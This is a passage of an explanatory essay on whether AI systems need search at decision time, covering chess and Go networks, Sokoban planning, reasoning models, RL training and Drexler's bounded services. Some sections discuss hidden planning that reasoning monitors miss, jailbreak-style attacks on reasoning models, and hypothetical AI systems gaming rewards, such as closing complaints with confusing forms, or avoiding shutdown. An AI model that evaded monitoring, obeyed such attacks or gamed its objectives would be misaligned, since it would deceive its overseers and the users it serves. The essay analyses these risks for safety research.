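When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead appeared to work normally, although the effects were somewhat smaller. They attribute the network's failures to a learned preference for safe play, which grows stronger in the late layers. To test this, they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

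That result supports their explanation, but the same shift also helped on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so some of the improvement probably comes from bolder play in general. The shift also made the network fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, while it solved 519 new ones.

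The late layers do far more good than harm in ordinary games. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network had a rating of 2,268, while the version without its last layer had a rating of 1,670. A preference for safety, like the shortcut of counting queens, can improve average play while causing bad moves in a few rare positions.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the winning move 93% of its visits on average, so training would have taught the network the right answer if these positions had come up. Given enough visits, tree search during play also solves forgotten puzzles, correcting the failure of the network's internal look-ahead, but it needs more visits because the last layer has lowered the winning move's probability.

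### Planning without a search to copy

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind designed a network that learns the game from rewards alone, with no tree search, no simulator to plan with and no expert's moves to copy. The network loops through its three layers three times before each move and keeps its activations for the next move.

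In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the activations at each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, these predictions mapped routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent replaced some that turned out to be blocked. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning method.

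The researchers then tried changing the plans and found that the agent acts on them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the plan avoided the short route and began along the long one. Changing the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%.

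*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the procedure in the weights of a similar network. Certain activations represent a planned push in a particular direction. Small filters copy that push to the next square, which extends the route step by step. At a wall, the network produces a negative value, which the filters carry back along the route to erase the last part. When two routes compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

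This network generates possible routes, prunes bad ones and chooses among the rest, so it is reasonable to call the procedure a search. Taufeeque and colleagues also call the network a mesa-optimizer, which they present as proof that such systems exist. Its internal objective differs slightly from the training reward, which included a small penalty for every step. The network doesn't track the length of a route and takes whichever one connects first, usually the shorter one. The mismatch is harmless here, but it is a small example of what Hubinger and his co-authors worried about.

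Extra thinking steps improve play. When researchers showed the network the opening position ten times before it moved, its solve rate rose by 4.7%. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the plans did, and that the plans became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of computation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network also learned to gain time by moving in circles at the start of a level while its plan improves, and shows that training rewards this.

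The search partly carries over to unfamiliar levels. Bush and colleagues saw the agent plan in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or vanished. Much larger boards were harder. The network in the 2025 study had trained only on 10×10 boards, and its route-extending filters were too weak to hold long routes together. The researchers had to strengthen those filters by a factor of 1.4 before the network could solve a 40×40 level, though its search method did not have to change.

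The Sokoban results provide some support for the claim that training selects for search when tasks are varied. But Sokoban almost requires planning, and this network's loops make planning easier. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, though they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

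### Reasoning in writing

A language model runs its network once for every token it writes. If it answers immediately, each answer token depends on a fixed number of layers. When it reasons in writing first, each new token becomes input for the next pass, so the model can carry out many more sequential steps and keep the results of earlier ones. Developers train models to do this well, largely by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer.

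A chain of reasoning uses some of the inference budget even when it isn't a search. For example, a model that adds up a column of numbers follows one path to the end. But a model can also learn to start again when it detects that a step has failed. If it does this while attempting a proof by induction, it is searching, because it has generated two continuations and compared them.

An outside program can also run the model many times and keep an answer that passes a check, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

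$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 2\%$, 100 attempts raise the chance of success to 87%. With $p = 0.01\%$, they raise it to only 1%, and a 50% chance would take about 6,900 attempts. The model's probabilities limit this search much as a network's priors limit tree search. The check is also essential, because without it nobody knows which of the 100 answers to use.

Sandmann and colleagues compare reasoning models to Leela on this point. A reasoning model guides a search through possible chains of reasoning, and training makes the successful chains more likely. Researchers disagree about whether such training adds new abilities or mostly makes existing ones more reliable.

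In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how well models solve easy competition mathematics problems without any written reasoning, by making them answer immediately. He expressed the results as a 50% time horizon, the time a person typically needs for problems that the model solves half the time. For the best models, it was a few minutes. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, estimated the human times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

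*Think Fast* (2026) extended the measurement to 43 benchmarks in different fields and to models as recent as GPT-5.5. According to Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, long horizons would be a safety concern, because people who monitor a model's written reasoning can't see planning that happens without it.

A model with a horizon of several minutes may recognize the type of problem and recall a method, as a strong chess player sees a good move at a glance. The horizon therefore doesn't show that the model searches internally for the equivalent of several minutes. The ability is also uneven. One commenter on the study reports that GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, can't reliably count down while replacing every multiple of 7 with another word. People find this easy, and writing out a few steps of arithmetic would probably fix the model's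 errors.

### Reasoning about unfamiliar tasks

Reasoning that a model learns from its training data may fail outside that data. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested this with language models trained from scratch in an artificial environment, where the researchers controlled the training data. They then changed the task, the length of the reasoning or the format of the question. Performance broke down as the tests moved further from the training data, and the paper calls step-by-step reasoning "a brittle mirage" under those conditions.

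The experiment clearly shows that a model can learn to produce something that looks like reasoning without learning a general method. However, its training was narrow. According to the argument of Hubinger and his co-authors, training on a small set of artificial tasks should favour stored patterns over a general procedure, so the result may be weak evidence about models trained on far more varied text and problems. Testing the same claim cleanly on those models is very difficult, because outsiders seldom know what was in the training data.

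ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt at such a test. It consists of small turn-based games, designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, every frontier system scored below 1%, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received best scores of 62.7% and, with a custom adapter, 99.9%.

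The same model achieved both results, but with different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and returns its actions to the game. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of reasoning effort.

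| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although the "low" setting did worse than "none". With the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning.

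Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", but that setting applies only to reasoning before each move. The model still takes many turns, observes what happens and writes things down, and with the adapter it can build on a long record of its own work. The score therefore doesn't show that Astra can solve these games in one pass, without search.

The gap between the harnesses shows how much a search depends on keeping its results. OpenAI had noticed this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness then in use deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped older moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record instead raised the score on the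 public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to a sixth.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize ran the September tests itself and also found large savings. On the games that Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. A token limit is therefore an unreliable guide to how much useful search a model can do, because a model that doesn't have to repeat itself gets further with the same number of tokens.

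The two scores can't show which of the adapter's features mattered most or how far Astra's training included similar games. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The standard score is still the fairer comparison between companies, but the higher score is more informative about what a fixed set of weights can do, since it shows that the same weights can score above 62.7%.

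Astra's search is easiest to see in a third setup, where it could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, extended it to cover fights and then patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. Anyone can play this game online, so Astra may have seen it and its solution in training. But Astra's weights stayed the same throughout, and it wrote its search programs specifically for this game.

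Later results support the same conclusion. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. In a separate competition for open-source programs that run offline, the best entry scored 72.56%.

Astra's success is evidence against a strong reading of the mirage result, that written reasoning fails whenever a task is new. It is consistent with a weaker reading, that learned reasoning is a policy for choosing the next step and can fail where training gave it no useful habits. For example, a model that never learned to check its first guess about a game's rules could use a lot of computation developing a wrong idea.

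### Reasoning under attack

Inputs designed to make a language model ignore its instructions or break its rules are the nearest equivalent to the positions that adversarial policies create in Go. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and other OpenAI researchers (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects against such inputs. They ran several kinds of attack on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how long the models reasoned. They gave the models no special training against the attacks. In many cases the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

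More reasoning didn't reliably help when the model's rules were ambiguous about whether a request was acceptable, since a model can reason its way to either answer. Zaremba and colleagues also describe attacks that cut the model's reasoning short or divert it to something useless. A reasoning model learns how long to think and what to think about, and an attacker can exploit those habits like any other learned behavior.

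Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits when they forced smaller, openly available models to reason for longer. When they dropped the assumption that an attacker never sees the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust.

If each step of reasoning has an independent 0.1% chance of containing something the model should not reveal, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000, even if the final answer is safe. Whether a longer search makes a system safer therefore depends partly on what the search exposes besides the answer.

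*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning adds more robustness the closer the parts of an attacked input are to the model's training data. In its experiments, models that were already fairly robust gained more from extra reasoning, and differences in model size didn't explain this. Even light training on attacked inputs could therefore make later reasoning more effective.

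Similarly, after nine rounds of training against ring attacks, KataGo defended against them better with the same amount of search, but the strongest attack still won more than half its games at 4,096 visits.

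## Whether new strategies require fresh search

A strategy can surprise every person who sees it and still be familiar to the program that plays it. AlphaGo Zero had arrived at its unusual corner sequences during self-play, so it didn't have to invent them when it later used them against an opponent. Whether a policy can do something new without searching depends on what "new" means, and three cases need separate names:

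- A strategy is new to people if training found it and no human had.
- A new combination joins things that the system learned separately, and the joining happens at decision time.
- An unprecedented strategy is one that neither people nor the training process had found, and that takes more than joining learned parts.

Suppose a chess network has learned through self-play to give up its queen for a slow attack that human players consider unsound. The sacrifice is new to people but not to the network. A board with three queens and a pinned knight is a new combination for the network if it has met extra queens and pins only separately. A defensive formation would be unprecedented if it appeared in none of the network's training games and went against all its habits.

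### The argument for fresh search

Fresh search is search on the present problem whose result training did not already contain. The argument that new strategies require it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A policy reproduces what training rewarded and interpolates between the cases it has met.
2. A new strategy lies outside what training rewarded.
3. So a system can find a new strategy only by generating candidates and testing them on the problem itself.

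Millidge's example of a textbook from the year 2100 is a version of this argument, since fitting the training text more closely doesn't help a model produce a book that isn't in it. In a footnote to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he allowed one exception, that a model could generalize wrongly and reach a correct solution by accident. There might be a "sweet spot" where a model is strong enough to do this but too weak to imitate the text accurately. He expected such accidents to become less likely as models improve.

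The example is most convincing for a model trained only to imitate. But even such a model assigns some probability to sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, so the book's absence from that data doesn't show that the model can't produce it.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. High skill at one task is therefore little evidence of how the system would handle others. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced. One of his categories of generalization covers only situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, which is close to what "unprecedented" means here.

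Chollet distinguishes fixed skill from adaptation, but it doesn't follow that every new strategy requires adaptation. He addressed part of this gap in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did well on his first set of puzzles. He wrote that adapting to novelty requires a store of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program for the task, and he described o3 as searching for such programs in its written reasoning. On this view, even a new combination requires search, which is a stronger claim than Millidge's and easier to test.

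### Strategies that training found first

The second premise fails for strategies that are new only to people, because self-play can find and reward them before any human does.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract new strategies from AlphaZero's chess network and teach them to people. They ran AlphaZero's search on a position and compared the line it chose with lines it rejected. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that was consistently stronger along the chosen line, and treated it as a candidate concept.

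To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because the network's activations on human games could account for those concepts about as well as its activations on AlphaZero's own games.

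Four top grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then attempted puzzles built from the surviving concepts. After they studied AlphaZero's solutions, their scores on new puzzles testing the same concepts rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

The tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the fourth. That would mean 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 afterwards, with the smallest improvement being a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In one puzzle AlphaZero forced an immediate draw, and the grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw and gave the opponent chances to make a mistake.

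The players' comments are more convincing than the scores. In one position, most players would develop a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with it, provoked a pawn move and only then retreated to that square. The displaced pawn leaves the enemy king weaker, though the detour looks like a waste of time. In one line, White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster had chosen the natural move and called AlphaZero's clever after seeing the analysis. Provoking a pawn move is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues consider AlphaZero's combination of it with a positional queen sacrifice potentially new.

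At least the first move of many of these plans seems to be stored in the policy network's weights, rather than found only through search. The solutions shown to the grandmasters came from searches of up to 10,000 simulations, so they don't show what the policy would choose on its own. But the researchers picked positions where the final network's policy, before any search, preferred a different move from the policy of a version 75 Elo points weaker. By copying the teacher's policy, the student network also learned to choose the teacher's moves in positions it had not trained on. Nobody tested whether the policy could carry out a whole plan without search.

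A defender of the argument can correctly reply that search found these strategies, since AlphaZero searched on every move of its training games. But that search took place during training, on other positions, and the system that benefits from it can answer immediately, so the reply doesn't show that new strategies require fresh search.

### Move 37

In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, its move 37 placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Schut and colleagues cite the move as an example of knowledge found only in the machine. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, the same as its estimate for Lee's move 78 two games later.

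This version of AlphaGo had learned its policy from human games and then improved it through self-play. Its search took its priors from a network that predicted human moves. That network gave move 37 a prior of about 1 in 10,000, so a policy that picked the most likely move would never have chosen it, and AlphaGo needed search to find it. Under AlphaGo Zero's selection rule, a move with prior $P$ whose starting value equals the favourite's gets its first visit after about $1/P$ visits, or about 10,000 for move 37. AlphaGo used a somewhat different rule, so this is only a rough guide, but a brief search would probably have missed the move.

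AlphaGo's search kept returning to move 37 partly because of the value network, which had trained on positions from self-play and could evaluate the result of the move without any human precedent. Training supplied much of the judgement, and search applied it to a move that the policy had given a very low probability. Move 37 is therefore weaker evidence of invention during search than its fame suggests. A program trained on the results of such searches, as in the AlphaZero loop, can learn to consider similar moves at once.

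### Combining what training taught separately

The chess network that Mészáros and colleagues tested solved puzzles with promoted pieces almost as well as ordinary ones in a single pass, although its training included no boards with promoted pieces. The first premise makes a policy sound like a lookup table with some smoothing between entries, but this network did better than that.

The ability to combine skills matters because training is unlikely to cover all the combinations evenly. A system with 100 separate skills has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 triples. In 2025 several groups tested whether reinforcement learning teaches language models to combine skills.

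The clearest success is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. Training covered features such as rotating boxes, moving boxes and gravity. The researchers then asked for combinations that training had left out, such as a box that both rotates and moves. Before reinforcement learning, the model almost never wrote a program that passed every test for these combinations. Afterwards, it did so 60–70% of the time.

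*OMEGA* (2025) found much less transfer in mathematics. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on the two skills in each pair separately and often scored above 69% on each, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to problems that required both. According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, the two results differ because a programmer can join two parts of a simulation almost mechanically, while a mathematical problem may require a new step that connects the skills. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the successful result may not extend to problems that need such a step.

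A smaller experiment suggests that models must learn component skills before learning to combine them. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters that copied worked examples of combined tasks scored 10.46% on a zero-shot test, which used a kind of problem left out of training. A model that first learned the component skills and then practised combining them through reinforcement learning scored 36.93%.

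Some tasks that seem to require a new combination of skills only require more repetitions of a familiar step. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the answer to one problem became an input to the next. Models trained on chains of two problems did much better on chains of three than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.39% accuracy, against 40.27%, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.38%, against 58.49%. But a chain of three repeats an operation that the models had practised in chains of two.

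Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the effect of a solution's structure from that of its length using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions differ in shape. For example, $(2+3)\times(7-5)$ splits the work evenly between two parts, while $7-(5-(3-2))$ puts nearly all of it in the part on the right. Trained models could handle more numbers than before and shapes absent from training. But they learned the balanced shapes first and stayed unreliable on those with most of the work on the right, even when both had the same depth. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly treats longer tasks, switching between skills, and steps that depend on something much earlier in the solution as three separate obstacles.

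The first premise is therefore too strong, though these models may have searched to some extent, since they write out their answers over many steps. The results are still evidence against the idea that training limits a policy to the combinations that came up in training.

None of the experiments shows an unprecedented strategy. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the model's accuracy stayed near zero on motions that repeat perfectly, which require discovering an invariant, a quantity that never changes. *OMEGA* also reports accuracy near zero in most settings that require a different solution method. The line between a new combination and an unprecedented strategy isn't sharp, because every chess plan is a combination of legal moves and every proof a combination of symbols. A useful test is whether learning the parts suggests how to combine them, as it does for adding gravity to a moving box but not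 for finding a new invariant.

### Does reinforcement learning teach language models anything new?

If training by reward can find strategies that no human knew in chess, it might do the same in language models. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They compared trained models with the same models before this training, called base models.

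The table gives pass@k results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 others. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, so it equals ordinary accuracy when $k = 1$. A large $k$ shows how many problems the model can solve at all, provided a checker can identify the correct attempts.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
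|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model much more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but slightly reduced the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. This pattern held across several model families, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

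With hundreds of attempts, a model may hit a short numerical answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, and usually found at least one solution they accepted as valid. Their standard may have been generous, because one of the two solutions they print as correct, to a problem about a town whose residents own rings, golf clubs and garden spades, gets two sums wrong by 100 each and reaches the right answer, 73, only because the errors cancel. Luck is a less likely explanation in programming, where the code has to pass a set of tests. In one block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not.

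Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning discovers so much in Go and so little in language models because the number of possible texts is huge. A Go program can start from random moves and still win some games, but random text almost never solves an equation, so a language model has to start from what it learned in pretraining. Attempts that stray far from this mostly fail, so training discourages them. They found that copying solutions from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve, because the stronger model supplied approaches that the weaker one would not have tried.

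Sampling 256 attempts from a base model and checking each one is a simple form of search. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model to find some of the same solutions on its first attempt, much as distillation trains a network to reproduce the results of tree search. The results therefore support the first premise for this kind of training, but they don't show that a small budget prevents the model from using solutions the search would have found.

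### Longer training and larger budgets

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) directly challenged this conclusion. Its developers trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, with settings intended to keep it exploring. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at NVIDIA themselves, retested ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model had missed and missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would produce some changes in both directions, because a rare success can appear in one run and not the next, but it wouldn't make losses more than three times as common as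 gains.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the totals don't show. On a hard graph-colouring task, one attempt succeeded 12% of the time before training and 96% after it, and both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting legs, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the original model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%. On a few other tasks, including one-dimensional ARC puzzles, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. The developers were therefore right that some gains remain when models get many attempts, although such gains were uncommon.

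Later work casts doubt on the measure itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of them, even on a benchmark outside the training data, but it stopped solving a growing number of other problems. A fall in the total number of solvable problems can therefore hide real gains. But the paper overstates those gains by describing the new problems as ones the base model "cannot reach at all", since 256 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 1%.

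Standard RLVR learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, because no attempt scores better than another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum as a way past the base model's limits. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on solvable problems could have this effect. If a solution takes $m$ steps and each succeeds independently with probability $q$, the whole solution succeeds with probability

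$$q^m$$

If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q = 0.6$, a single attempt succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 27,000, and 256 attempts have less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. If $q$ rises to 0.9, a single attempt succeeds 12% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that had seemed out of reach without having learned any new kind of step.

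*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also supports the sceptics. It concludes that training changed which answers a model gave in arithmetic but left its internal representations of reasoning errors much the same. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a compromise in which RLVR mainly refines a model's choices on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

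Part of the dispute comes from treating "the model can do this" as a yes-or-no question. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives every possible finite text some probability above zero. If a solution has a probability of one in a million per attempt, a system needs about 700,000 attempts for an even chance of finding it. Training that raises the probability to 10% reduces that number to about seven. This may be only sharpening by Yue and colleagues' measure, but it lets a system that can make only a few attempts regularly use a strategy it would otherwise almost never find.

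These experiments used fairly small models, mostly with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and mostly problems with known answers. Finding a solution that nobody has found before is a harder test, and the systems that have passed it used extensive search.

### Discoveries from search on a single problem

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the next round builds on the better ones. The models' weights stay fixed, so the system keeps whatever it learns about the problem in its growing collection of programs.

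AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The developers say that AlphaEvolve can succeed with thousands of samples from its language models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. A version that always started again from the original program instead of building on earlier improvements did worse, so the language models' knowledge was evidently not enough without the accumulated results of the search.

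AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For the hardest problems, it adds reinforcement learning at test time. It generates many variants of the problem, tries to prove them and trains on its successes, which gradually makes it better at solving the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

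AlphaProof is hard to classify as either policy or search because it retrains its policy for a single problem. A limit on tree search alone would not cover most of that computation. A copy of the updated network could later use what it had learned with little computation.

AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve both depend on a reliable checker. Both also search by design, so their success can't show that a learned policy would have failed without search. Olympiad problems have known solutions, so AlphaProof's proofs were new to the system but not necessarily to people. The strongest evidence for fresh search is that AlphaEvolve performed worse when it couldn't build on its own results.

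### Generating a strategy and knowing that it works

A policy without search can produce strategies that are new to people if training found them. It can also produce new combinations, most reliably when it has mastered the parts and they fit together in an obvious way. The argument for fresh search is much stronger for unprecedented strategies, although a policy can produce those too. A network in an unfamiliar position may play almost anything, including a brilliant move. The early version of KataGo that escaped ring attacks played defensive moves without detecting that they were needed.

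If nothing like a good new strategy came up in training, a policy has no basis for choosing it over the many bad ideas that look equally strange. The system therefore has to try the strategy out, in a simulation, with a checker or in the world. One lucky success may be enough, because the system, or anyone who copies it, can then repeat the strategy without searching again.

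## Whether small budgets per task limit dangerous novelty

Dangerous novelty means a system reaching a goal in a harmful way that its designers and testers did not foresee. They can't write a test for something they haven't thought of, so it would help if the system were unlikely to find it. If finding it takes many attempts, a tight limit on the compute for each task might be enough to make that unlikely.

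### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) bases its picture of AI safety partly on limits of this kind. Drexler expected advanced AI to be a large collection of services, each designed to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", rather than the single, generally intelligent agent with open-ended goals that others had often imagined. Google's translation system, for example, only has to translate the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent translator would have the same task.

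His argument that such services have little room for unforeseen plans runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers give a service a task of limited scope and duration, and they count the computing resources it uses as a cost.
2. Optimizing the service for that task strips out whatever doesn't contribute to it, much as a racing car has no room for a busload of passengers.
3. A perverse plan reaches the goal through an unexpected mechanism with surprising side effects. Working one out takes information, modelling and planning that the service doesn't otherwise need.
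4. A lean service therefore has little scope to form perverse plans, including ones that nobody has ever considered.

Drexler applies the same reasoning to the subgoals people most often fear in advanced AI, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. These can be useful to an agent with goals in the distant future, but they are a waste of effort for a service that has to finish a translation in a second.

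He acknowledges that a service might still do things its developers don't know about, but argues that it won't do things that both use a lot of resources and are irrelevant to its objectives. He also warns that a system trained by reward to move as much money as possible into certain accounts, with full access to the internet, might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price. He doesn't recommend tasks of this kind, because the goal has no natural limit.

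### When training has already paid for the plan

The third step may not hold, because it assumes that the service would have to work out a perverse plan while doing its task. Training may already have produced the plan, in which case the service can use it with almost no extra computation.

Drexler's report contains the main premise of this reply, which is that developers can spread the cost of training over any number of systems, so with $N$ agents each one's share is only $1/N$. He uses this to explain why self-driving cars that learn from a whole fleet's experience will outperform cars that learn alone. If training happens to reward a harmful shortcut, the cost of finding that shortcut is spread over the systems in the same way.

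A service that answers customer complaints might be rewarded for every complaint it closes. Training might then teach it to send customers a confusing form, because many of them give up when they get one. Sending the form takes less computation than solving the problem, so a penalty on computation would favour it. Drexler's limit would not rule this out, because it excludes behaviour that takes a lot of computation and is irrelevant to the objective, and the form serves the objective the developers wrote down.

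There are two good replies on Drexler's behalf. First, he wanted developers to limit much more than the compute for each task. His report also discusses restricting a system's inputs, model size and training time so that it never acquires off-task abilities. Second, central training lets developers test a system before release, and a shortcut that comes up often in use should also come up often in tests.

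Recent systems have weakened the case for relying on narrow models. Drexler wrote in 2019 that an efficient translation system will never plan a route for a vehicle. Developers now train one large model on very varied material and then give it narrow tasks. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own route-finding program for a maze game, and it also proves theorems. A company could still build narrow models, and Drexler's argument largely applies to those.

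AlphaZero's chess plans were new to top grandmasters, but the program had learned them in training. A small budget per task does nothing to prevent strategies of this kind. It can limit only what the system would have to work out during the task, beyond what it had already learned. Testing is a better defence against learned strategies, provided the testers recognize what they are seeing.

### Trading search for training in Hex

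In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the board game Hex to measure how much search extra training can replace. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. He rated these versions by having them play each other, and set the rating scale with matches against a program that plays these boards perfectly.

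The programs searched 64 positions per move during training. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search at test time between one position and 512. More search made a program stronger, and so did more training. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could do with about one fifteenth of the compute at test time and play equally well. As a formula,

$$T \propto C^{-1.18}$$

where $C$ is the compute used in training, $T$ is the compute used at test time for a fixed level of play, and 1.18 is the base-10 logarithm of 15. If someone capped the program at 1/225 of its former search, its developer could make up the loss by training with 100 times the compute. The trade stops at a search of a single position, because the program then has no search left to give up.

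Jones had expected compute at test time to be much "cheaper" than compute in training, and was surprised that the two could be traded so evenly. He thinks this is because a search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve decisions over the whole distribution of positions.

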